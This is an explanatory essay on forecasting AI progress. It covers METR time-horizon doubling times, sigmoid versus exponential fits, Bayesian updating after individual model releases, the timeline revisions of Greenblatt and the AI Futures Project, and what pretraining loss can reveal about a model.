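A flexible curve will fit past data at least as well as a simple one. A quadratic, for instance, becomes a straight line when its squared term is zero, so it can never fit the same data worse than a line does. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted later models that were left out of the fit, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. For the time horizon, it fitted each curve to the models released up to January 2024 and measured the error on later ones. It then added the next data point, refitted the curves and repeated this to the end of the record. The other measures had later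 starting points, ranging from June 2024 for the ECI to January 2025 for WeirdML.

Epoch AI measured errors over several periods but decided in advance to rely mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. To check whether the ranking depended on one model, it removed each observation in turn, or each continuous tenth of the daily data, and compared the curves again. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials stayed in the group of best performers.

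With all four ways of preparing the data, the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. For all three, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

The split benefits from hindsight, because Epoch AI knew in April 2026 that reasoning models should have their own line, and nobody forecasting from data up to January 2024 could have known that. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. It could not isolate the cause either, because developers started using more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and written-out reasoning within the same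 few months.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow external tools. Epoch AI suggested that recent training had not focused on such restricted conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change with confidence. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. The study is good evidence of faster progress in those fields, but weak evidence about fields where success is harder to check.

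The split between reasoning models and other models affects which trend line suits a release. A reasoning model that beats a line fitted to all models since 2023 may only be keeping up with other reasoning models.

### How the estimated doubling time fell

METR's estimate of the frontier horizon's doubling time fell from about seven months in March 2025 to about 3.6 months in November 2026. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year at the earlier rate and tenfold at the later one. New models, new tasks and shorter windows all contributed to the change.

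The January 2026 revision makes it possible to partly separate these causes. The enlarged suite had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR calculated the doubling time for several periods with both the old and the new suite.

| Period | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
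| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Most of the fall in the horizon's estimated doubling time, from 196 to 89 days, came from starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019. With the old tasks, the later start cuts the estimate by 87 days, and switching to the new tasks cuts another 20. The later start gives a lower figure partly because the horizon did grow faster among the newer models, but a two-year window is also more exposed to error in the latest measurements. New models had little effect on the long-run trend. Greenblatt put its doubling time at about 210 days in August 2025, and METR's old suite still gave 196 after that autumn's releases.

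The trends from the two suites are not perfectly comparable, because METR retested only 14 of its 33 models and the new trend used 11 record-setting models instead of 17. The identical results since 2019 are also weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them.

The new tasks steepened the recent trend by lowering the older models' horizons and raising those of the newer ones. The original GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The increase between the two models grew from about 25-fold to 61-fold, and the doubling time fell from just over six months to just under five. METR concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty and so reflected a slightly different trend. Neither suite gives the true rate for software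 work in general.

The November estimate from Kinniment and colleagues is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This looks like a further acceleration compared with January's 131 days since 2023, but a slowdown compared with January's 89 days since 2024. METR also added harder tasks and newer models between the estimates, so the headline figures alone cannot show whether growth sped up during 2026. In both the January and November estimates, the frontier has doubled much faster since 2023 than the original seven-month estimate implied.

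### Exponential growth or a sigmoid

None of Epoch AI's eight curves has a ceiling. A sigmoid does: it rises slowly, then steeply, and finally levels off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data supported such a curve about as well as an exponential one. They fitted this formula to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

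h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The other two parameters set the speed and timing of the rise. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, which the fit placed on 6 June 2025. The frontier horizon was around 100 minutes on that date, which implies a ceiling of a little over three hours.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason to expect a plateau. They treated a model's horizon as the product of its base ability and a boost from reasoning:

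h = γ₁b(1 + γ₂r)

The base ability b and the reasoning ability r each follow a sigmoid. The product of several sigmoids that rise one after another can look exponential for a long time, because each new technology takes off as the previous one levels off. The paper proves that this kind of growth ends after the last technology passes its inflection point. In the paper's fit, base ability passed that point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass it in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026, then flattens unless a new breakthrough arrives.

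Ge and colleagues reported that the simple sigmoid fitted the data much better than METR's exponential curve, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But they had fitted the sigmoid by minimising that same error, which is based on differences in minutes, whereas METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Measured in minutes, a four-minute error counts the same for GPT-5, with a horizon of over two hours, as for GPT-4, with a horizon of about five minutes. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and that they had tested the curves on the same data they used to fit them. They presented the plateau as a plausible alternative and did not claim that it was a rigorous forecast.

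METR objects that the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential curve, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. When a sigmoid has reached a tenth of its ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential curve it started on. At the inflection point it is 50% below, a factor of two, which is about the error METR has historically attached to a single model's horizon. Detecting a plateau therefore takes several models released after the inflection point. Ge and colleagues agreed that the data alone could not rule out either shape.

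Later results have not fit either of the paper's curves. METR had measured Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, although the confidence interval included a three-hour ceiling. Opus 4.6 followed at about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Even the lowest adjusted estimate for Opus 4.6, 5 hours 20 minutes, is well above the simple sigmoid's ceiling.

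The curve with separate base and reasoning abilities allowed more growth. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of just under three hours, which would grow to about six hours by July 2026 if it doubled every seven months. Reasoning would then have been halfway to its maximum, so further gains from it could at most double the horizon, to about 12 hours. Mythos Preview probably exceeded that in April, and Kinniment and colleagues reported more than twice as much, 27 hours, in November. The paper's claim that exponential growth requires new breakthroughs is harder to test, since its defenders can attribute the later gains to a breakthrough.

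*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, groups this forecast with other plateaus that experts predicted too early. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters repeatedly expected growth in solar power to do the same. The essay accepts that every exponential trend ends eventually. The airspeed record, for example, rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour. But the essay objects to assuming that the end has come at the moment of the analysis. The birth-rate and solar examples show that forecasters can make this mistake for years, but the essay chose them because the forecasts were wrong, so they cannot show how often such forecasts fail.

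The essay recommends Lindy's Law for people who do not understand what drives a trend. Under this rule of thumb, a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. Counting from 2019, AI's rapid progress had lasted seven years, so the essay puts the chance that it ends within another two years at 22% (1 − 7/9). The result also depends on the start date. If the current trend began with OpenAI's first reasoning model in September 2024, it has lasted about two years, and the same rule gives a 50% chance that it ends within the next two.

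## How far one release should move a forecast

A new model rarely lands exactly on the trend line. How far a miss should move a forecast depends partly on how much the new result changes the fitted line and partly on what the forecaster expected beforehand.

Suppose developers release a flagship model every four months, and the time horizon doubles each time. Then a new model has the same horizon as its predecessor, which puts it one doubling below the trend line.

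### Refitting the trend line

The usual way to fit a line is least squares, which finds the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. Number the releases x = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let y be the number of doublings since the first release in the fit. The slope, in doublings per release, is

slope = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of x and y. With eight releases, the values of y are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 6. The top of the fraction comes to 38.5 and the bottom to 42, so the slope is 0.92. Dividing four months by 0.92 gives the new doubling time, about 4.4 months. The table repeats the calculation for an analyst who uses only the last four releases, or only the last two.

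| Releases in the fit | Values of y | Slope | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6 | 38.5 / 42 = 0.92 | 4.4 months |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2, 2 | 3.5 / 5 = 0.70 | 5.7 months |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0 / 0.5 = 0 | No growth |

If the newest of n evenly spaced releases is one doubling off the trend line, the slope changes by 6/(n(n + 1)) doublings per release. The change is one twelfth of a doubling with eight releases, three tenths with four and one full doubling with two. With twice as many releases, the effect is roughly a quarter as large.

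Forecast dates move further than the doubling time does, because the new line is lower as well as flatter. For example, the old line reaches a horizon eight times its value for today after three doublings, or 12 months. The eight-point line reaches that same horizon in about 15 months and the four-point line in about 21, while the two-point line never reaches it.

### Estimating the chance that the pace has changed

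Refitting the trend assumes that a single constant pace produced all the points, so it cannot show how likely it is that the pace has changed. A forecaster can estimate this with Bayes' rule. They start with a probability that the pace has changed and a probability that it hasn't, then shift probability towards whichever possibility better predicted the new result.

In the example, the last model before the disappointing one is at level 0, and each doubling adds one level. The next two releases should reach levels 1 and 2 if the old pace continues, or 0.5 and 1 if it has halved. Before seeing either release, the forecaster gives the halved pace a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9.

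Results scatter around these predictions because of measurement error and real differences between models. The example assumes the scatter is normally distributed with a combined variance of 0.5 squared doublings, or a standard deviation of about 0.7 doublings. That variance is roughly realistic, since METR's historical error of about a factor of two either way, read as a 95% interval, would account for half of it.

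The likelihood ratio compares how well the two possibilities predicted a result:

likelihood ratio = exp([(y − a)² − (y − b)²] / 2v)

Here y is the measured level, a is the old pace's prediction, b is the halved pace's prediction and v is the variance. Since 2v equals 1, dividing by it changes nothing. For the first release, the squared misses are 1 and 0.25. The ratio is therefore e^0.75, or about 2.1, which raises the odds from 0.11 to 0.24 and the probability from 10% to about 19%.

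The second release improves by a full doubling, to level 1. That is again one doubling below the old trend, but exactly the level expected at the halved pace.

| Release | Measured level | Old pace predicts | Halved pace predicts | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the pace has halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either | – | – | – | – | 10% |
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 19% |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 39% |

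After one release that showed no progress, the old pace is still four times as likely as the halved one. The forecast date also moves little. If some danger lies six doublings above level 0, it arrives 24 months after the level 0 model at the old pace and 48 months after it at the halved pace. The probability-weighted average of the two starts at about 26 months, rises to about 29 after the first release and reaches 33 after the second.

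A noisier measurement moves the forecast even less. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, implies a measurement variance of about 0.86. If the first release had that much measurement error, plus the same real variation between models, it would raise the forecast only from 10% to about 13%.

### When two releases share an error

Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the errors are independent, meaning that a low result for one model does not make a low result for the next more likely. Real releases often break this assumption. METR may test both models on the same suite, which may contain few tasks of the type they are good at. One company may build both on the same pretrained model, or a single delay may push back both release dates.

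If the errors in the example have a correlation of 0.5, the two releases together raise the probability from 10% to 23% instead of 39%. With a correlation of 0.8, they raise it to only 14%, less than the first release did alone. Both models were exactly one doubling below the old trend, as a shared error would produce, whereas a halved pace should have made the gap grow.

The calculation also leaves out a third possibility, a one-time setback after which growth continues at the old pace. This would put the two releases at levels 0 and 1, exactly where they were. If the forecaster had begun with 80% for the old pace and 10% for each alternative, the probabilities after two releases would be 38% for the old pace, 35% for a setback and 27% for a halved pace. The third release would help to distinguish these possibilities, because they predict levels 3, 2 and 1.5 respectively.

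### Why expectations matter

A release that matches the trend is also evidence. If the first release in the example had reached level 1, the chance that the pace had halved would have fallen from 10% to 8%, and a second on-trend release would have cut it to 3%. These changes are small because the forecaster already expected the old pace to continue. On-trend releases rarely make news, and someone who revises a forecast only after surprising releases will overestimate the chance that the trend has broken.

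How far a release moves a forecast also depends on the starting probability. The same disappointing first release raises a 1% forecast to about 2% and a 50% forecast to 68%.

When forecasters consider more than two possible paces of progress, the same evidence can move them in opposite directions. In an online debate about an apparent fall in the doubling time from seven months to four, one forecaster argued that the right update depended on a person's starting estimate of the chance of AGI by 2027. Someone at 50% should go a little lower, someone at 20–25% should stay about the same, and someone at 10% or less should probably go up. These updates are consistent because evidence for a moderately fast pace counts against both the very fast progress the first person was counting on and the slow progress the last one expected.

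### Was o3 an outlier?

METR published its trend in March 2025, and OpenAI released o3 to the public the following month. o3 was the first model to advance the frontier after publication, and it was well above the trend line. Because every earlier record, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had fallen almost perfectly on the line, one critic suspected that METR had overfitted, meaning that it had matched its curve to chance variation in the old data.

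A defender of the trend replied that nobody should update much on o3 in either direction before seeing the next few models, because the trend was reliable only over several releases and could not predict when anything would happen to within six months. An outlier would badly mislead a forecaster who extrapolated from the last two points, but forecasters could avoid this by using more points.

A straight line has only two adjustable numbers, so it has little room to overfit. But the critic's observation still matters for the calculation above, because if the old points lie unusually close to the line, a forecaster who estimates the scatter from them will underestimate future scatter and treat an ordinary miss as proof of a new trend.

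The next models, from Grok 4 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, stayed above the trend line. Greenblatt noted in August 2025 that the data still fitted a one-time bump at o3 followed by growth near the historical rate. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 then rose further above the line, which a one-time bump does not explain. In hindsight, o3 was an early sign of faster growth, but the defender's advice to wait was reasonable because nobody could tell from o3 alone whether it was a bump or the start of a new trend.

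### Greenblatt's cut in August 2025

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029, and 50% by the start of 2033. In August, two weeks after GPT-5 came out, Greenblatt cut these to about 15% and 45%.

The forecast moved later even though the time horizon had grown faster than its historical rate that year. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that much larger reinforcement learning runs would bring even faster growth, such as a horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. That was evidence against the very fast scenario, and most of the chance of automation by 2029 had depended on that scenario.

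The longer-range forecast moved less because the same evidence also made Greenblatt more confident that fast progress would last, and less worried that AI had neared the top of a sigmoid curve soon after GPT-4.

A reader of the Redwood Research blog asked whether this was too large an update from a single model, suggesting that OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run, or to avoid alarming the public, while it continued to develop better models. Greenblatt, who works at Redwood, an AI safety organisation, replied that most of the update did not come from GPT-5. Greenblatt had only used its release as an occasion to write up the whole year's evidence, and said that a title making this clear might have been more accurate.

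Greenblatt's numbers support this reply. Going from 25% to 15% multiplies the odds by 0.53, so he treated the evidence as about half as likely if automation was coming by 2029 as if it was not. In the invented example, one release with no progress shifted the odds by about as much. Greenblatt's shift was based on almost eight months of releases, including several large training runs that produced no very large jump.

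Nobody can score the 2029 probability yet, but Greenblatt also forecast a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years, which can be checked earlier. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, that gives a horizon of 15 to 16 hours by mid-November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours that month. Part of the gap may come from the change of tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 3 hours 34 minutes on METR's enlarged task suite, and 170-day doublings from there give about 24 hours. The forecast was too slow from either starting point, but by much less from the second.

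### The argument over Claude Opus 4.5

Three months after Greenblatt's cut, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and METR's first estimate of its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. One commenter argued that people were reading too much into this figure, because Opus 4.5 stood out much less on other measures. To check, the commenter assumed that the larger Opus models had improved since Opus 4 at the same rate as Claude Sonnet did from version 4 to 4.5, and calculated how far ahead of schedule Opus 4.5 was on each measure.

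| Measure | Opus 4.5 compared with the expected date |
|---|---|
| METR 50% time horizon | 4.5 months ahead |
| Overall accuracy on METR's tasks | 2.4 months ahead |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.3 months ahead |
| SWE-bench, a programming benchmark | About on schedule |
| METR 80% time horizon | About 1 month behind |

The commenter concluded that the 50% horizon was the outlier and that a realistic value was 190 to 210 minutes, well inside METR's confidence interval. Using other measures to correct a noisy one is sound in principle, and it is a better response to a wide interval than accepting or ignoring the central figure. The expected schedule was the weak part because it was based on only two Sonnet models, so any error in either model's score directly affected the rate, as in the two-point fit above.

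Later evidence went against the correction. When METR enlarged its task suite, its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose, although many of the tasks were the same. If Opus 4.5's time horizon had been 200 minutes, even METR's lowest adjusted estimate for Opus 4.6, 5 hours 20 minutes, would imply a 60% increase in under three months.

Programmers' opinions changed even faster than the measurements. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Wiblin (2026) recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and expected them to take another decade to work. Two months later, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Meanwhile, Wiblin was preparing a video on why experts expected AGI later than before, and many of them had changed their minds by the time it came out.

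But the ECI shows no matching break in late 2025, and Wiblin suggests that agents had become reliable enough that delegating a well-specified job was quicker than doing it yourself. A steady fall in the error rate can suddenly change which jobs are worth delegating. The programmers' surprise was therefore mostly evidence that they had expected too little, and only weak evidence that progress had sped up.

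### Greenblatt's reversal

By April 2026, Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 had almost doubled, from about 15% to somewhat under 30%. A footnote gives 26% for the strict version, in which losing all the human researchers would slow progress by only about 5%. That is almost the same as the forecast at the start of 2025.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both well above Greenblatt's expectations, but that this alone was not much of an update, because some models will always be large jumps. Opus 4.6 then beat expectations that Greenblatt had already raised. As in the invented example, the second surprise in the same direction mattered more than the first. The errors for the two Opus models were probably related, because both models came from one developer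 and METR measured them on a nearly saturated suite. Codex 5.2 came from a different company, which made a peculiarity of Anthropic's models a less likely explanation.

Greenblatt also had evidence that wasn't reflected in any trend line. Given a system for organising their work, AI agents had completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on very large software projects whose results were easy to check. Greenblatt had expected the time horizon on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but now estimated that it was about 20 times as long.

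A commenter on a copy of *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), another group's forecast, estimated how much of the change in Greenblatt's forecast came from the trend. If the length of task that AI can complete with 80% reliability kept doubling every 125 days, as in the latest trend, it would reach one month in February 2029. That was only about six months sooner than Greenblatt had forecast in August, yet Greenblatt's median date for full automation had moved about two years earlier, to early 2031. By the commenter's arithmetic, the trend accounted for only about a quarter of the change. Greenblatt attributed the rest to faster progress, more help from AI in AI research, and an earlier start to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, but added that these views were not very stable on reflection.

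### The AI Futures Project's revisions

That April forecast came from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI progresses from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. Its forecasters revise their dates roughly every quarter. Until August 2026, their main milestone was the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table shows the median forecasts of two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

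| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main evidence for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster time-horizon trend and Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods, including the speed-up AI gives to coding |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut the estimated current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. It cited METR's enlarged suite, three newly tested models and further analysis of the older ones. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive.

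*We need Git for AI Timelines* (2026) criticises that second change, which it estimates produced about half of Kokotajlo's 18-month shift. The update did not explain what had been impressive about Opus 4.6, so readers could not check the reasoning. It also risked counting the model twice, because Opus 4.6's long measured horizon had already helped to shorten the doubling time. An impression of the model is separate evidence only if the model did more useful work than its horizon would suggest.

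The same critique shows how inaccurate a two-point fit can be. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview five days after the April update, before METR had measured it. The critique compared an assumed 80% horizon of about 240 minutes with 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 and derived a doubling time of 34 to 40 days. In November, Kinniment and colleagues used many more models and estimated about 110 days.

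The August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), treated Mythos Preview more carefully. It started from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which the reported speed-up from AI in coding rose from 1.25 times to four times in seven months. The gain over working without AI therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling about every two months. But Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend, so the forecasters treated it as if it had arrived on the later date when the trend would have produced such a model. This lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought the growth was slower.

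The simplest version of the forecast uses Kokotajlo's estimates of two times for the current speed-up and 20 times for the level needed for an Automated Coder. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The final forecast of November 2027 also drew on a fuller model and other methods.

When a reader asked whether OpenAI's forthcoming Astra had influenced the August dates, one of the forecasters said it had not. They already expected a more powerful model every few months, so news that one was coming gave them little reason to change the dates.

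### The November revision

The largest revision of 2026 followed from evidence inside Anthropic rather than from a release. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used that evidence to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times. It guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration.

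Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. All the forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. At that milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

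To update, the forecasters ran their existing model many times and kept only the runs that matched the 1.7 figure. This method, a form of Bayes' rule, gave a median of February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 was slower than in most of the runs that reached 1.7. As with the refitted line, adding a second point made the forecast less extreme. Simpler extrapolations without the full model gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

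A result that a model considered this unlikely is evidence that the model is wrong, yet the filtered forecast still depends on the rest of that model. The forecasters partly acknowledge this weakness, and they examined several explanations for the result without reaching a firm conclusion. The 1.7 figure is also uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the true acceleration was near the bottom of METR's range, the case for such a large revision is much weaker.

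### How the forecasts have held up

None of the forecast milestones has come due, so the dates themselves cannot be scored. The assumed doubling times can be, at least roughly.

| Forecast | Assumed doubling time |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 5.6 months |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | 5.5 months |
| Lifland, April 2026 | 4.5 months |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | 4 months |
| Measured by Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months |

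All four assumptions were too slow by this measure, and both April revisions moved in the right direction but not far enough. The forecasters used overlapping data, so this is closer to one shared error than to four separate ones. METR's change of tasks again makes the comparison inexact. Cotra's January forecast did better because its range was wide, from 15 hours at the 20th percentile to 40 at the 80th, and November's result falls well within it.

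The AI Futures Project's estimate of the pace of AI progress relative to *AI 2027* moved in the same direction. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and by August their estimate was 70–90%.

Repeated revisions in one direction can mean that a forecaster is updating too little each time. A well-calibrated forecaster should not be able to predict which way the next revision will go. If either direction were equally likely, three revisions in a row towards earlier dates would happen one time in eight, so the run from April to November is only mild evidence of bias. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the bias was real and argues that people should have made many of November's updates months earlier, when Anthropic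 and OpenAI were already describing fast internal progress. Mowshowitz also worries that some forecasters have now updated too much, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

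## Finding out why a release landed above or below the trend

A forecaster who knows why a model landed above or below the trend does not have to wait for several more releases to judge whether the deviation will last. Some causes affect only one model, while others raise the performance of every later model.

| Cause | Evidence for it | What to expect from the next release |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement luck | The surprise shrinks on other measures or in a retest | A return to the old line |
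| Unusually large or small training run | Training compute, price or speed out of line with earlier models | Another surprise only if the developer changes the size of the run as much again |
| New training method | Scores rise while pretraining loss stays the same, and rivals improve once they adopt the method | The gain stays, and growth is faster while developers scale the method up |
| Product built for cost | A low price, or signs that the developer has a stronger model | A more expensive model can make up the shortfall |
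| Catching up with rivals | A jump over the developer's own models that only reaches the frontier | Gains at about the frontier's pace |
| Long gap before release | The developer finished the model well before releasing it | The same shortfall if the next model waits as long, and none if it doesn't |
| Change of pace | Several developers move further and further from the old line | A gap that keeps growing |

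Measurement error is easy to underrate when scores are close. On the public ECI, Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 126.2 (confidence interval 120.8 to 130.1) and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released 14 months later, a score of 128.8 (124.2 to 130.7). GPT-4o set a record, but much of its 2.6-point lead could be measurement error.

### GPT-4.5 and the limits of pretraining loss

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was unusually large. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* puts its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining, at ten times GPT-4's. In *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on the model, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, explains that no single computing cluster could supply enough power, so the company trained it across several. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $150 per million output tokens,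 15 and 10 times GPT-4o's prices.

GPT-4.5 scored lower overall than o1, which OpenAI had previewed five months earlier. If larger pretraining runs had stopped producing better models, later releases should have been disappointing too.

*Pre-training isn't dead* tests this explanation with eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months in 2024. The largest had about 400 times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the smallest. Meta had little time to improve its methods between releases, so the differences in the models' scores mostly reflect pretraining compute. By that standard, GPT-4.5 did at least as well as expected from a tenfold increase in compute. The comparison assumes that compute helped OpenAI's models about as much as Meta's.

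More direct evidence arrived in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses to support a proposal for limits based on loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation:

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, and N is the number of tokens. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-4o's loss was 0.904, equivalent to assigning every correct token a probability of 40.5%. GPT-4.5's was 0.876, equivalent to 41.6%.

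Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. At that rate, a small drop can represent many months of progress. GPT-4.5 came nine months after GPT-4o and reduced loss by about 15 months' worth of that trend, so as a pretrained model it was on schedule or ahead.

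Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, then compared loss with overall scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes internal benchmarks. The table combines figures from Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) and the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so losses are comparable only within one company. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the common name for an October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

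| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the AECI rose 22 points while loss hardly moved. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. That gap is wider than GPT-4's whole interval on the public ECI, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The three Sonnet models gained 10.5 points with no visible change in loss.

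Kaplan attributes these gains to large-scale reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure. A low loss suggests a minimum level of ability but not a maximum. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki also named advances outside pretraining as a challenge for the measure. Reinforcement learning may not account for all of the gains, because reasoning models also use more computing power for each answer.

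Two of Anthropic's 2026 updates brought similar gains on the AECI but different drops in loss. According to 机器之心, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points above Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 scored another 4.8 points higher. Loss fell by only 0.002 in the first update but by 0.011 in the second. The first gain therefore probably came mostly from training done after pretraining, while better pretraining probably contributed to the second.

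GPT-4.5's low score was a poor predictor of later releases. Two months later, OpenAI released o3, which scored 6.5 points above o1 at almost the same loss, so the gains from reasoning training had lasted and grown. Pretraining had not stalled either, since OpenAI's loss later fell faster than before.

The loss figures came out 21 months after GPT-4.5 launched, so nobody could use them to judge it at the time. But people could already see its high price and knew that it lacked o1's reasoning training. They could have compared it with other non-reasoning models, and it looked much better against those.

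Even that comparison would not have shown them how useful the model was for a particular job. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a "big disaster" from the company's point of view. Yet GPT-4.5 scored about four points higher than that model on the AECI.

### What training compute can explain

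Each numbered GPT generation up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reports that Rohan Pandey, who worked on GPT-5 at OpenAI, said GPT-5 did not continue this pattern. Continuing it would have taken about 10^27 operations. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5.

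Epoch AI thinks this happened because extra compute had become more valuable after pretraining than during it. In its example, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training. With the new reasoning techniques, the developer could get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million afterwards. Applying those techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and data, and OpenAI faced pressure from competitors to release something soon.

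Epoch AI did not expect this shortcut to last. While later training was a small share of total spending, developers could multiply it at little extra cost, but they could keep up their rate of increase for little more than a year. A forecaster who attributes a surprise to a new method should therefore also ask how much further the developer can scale it.

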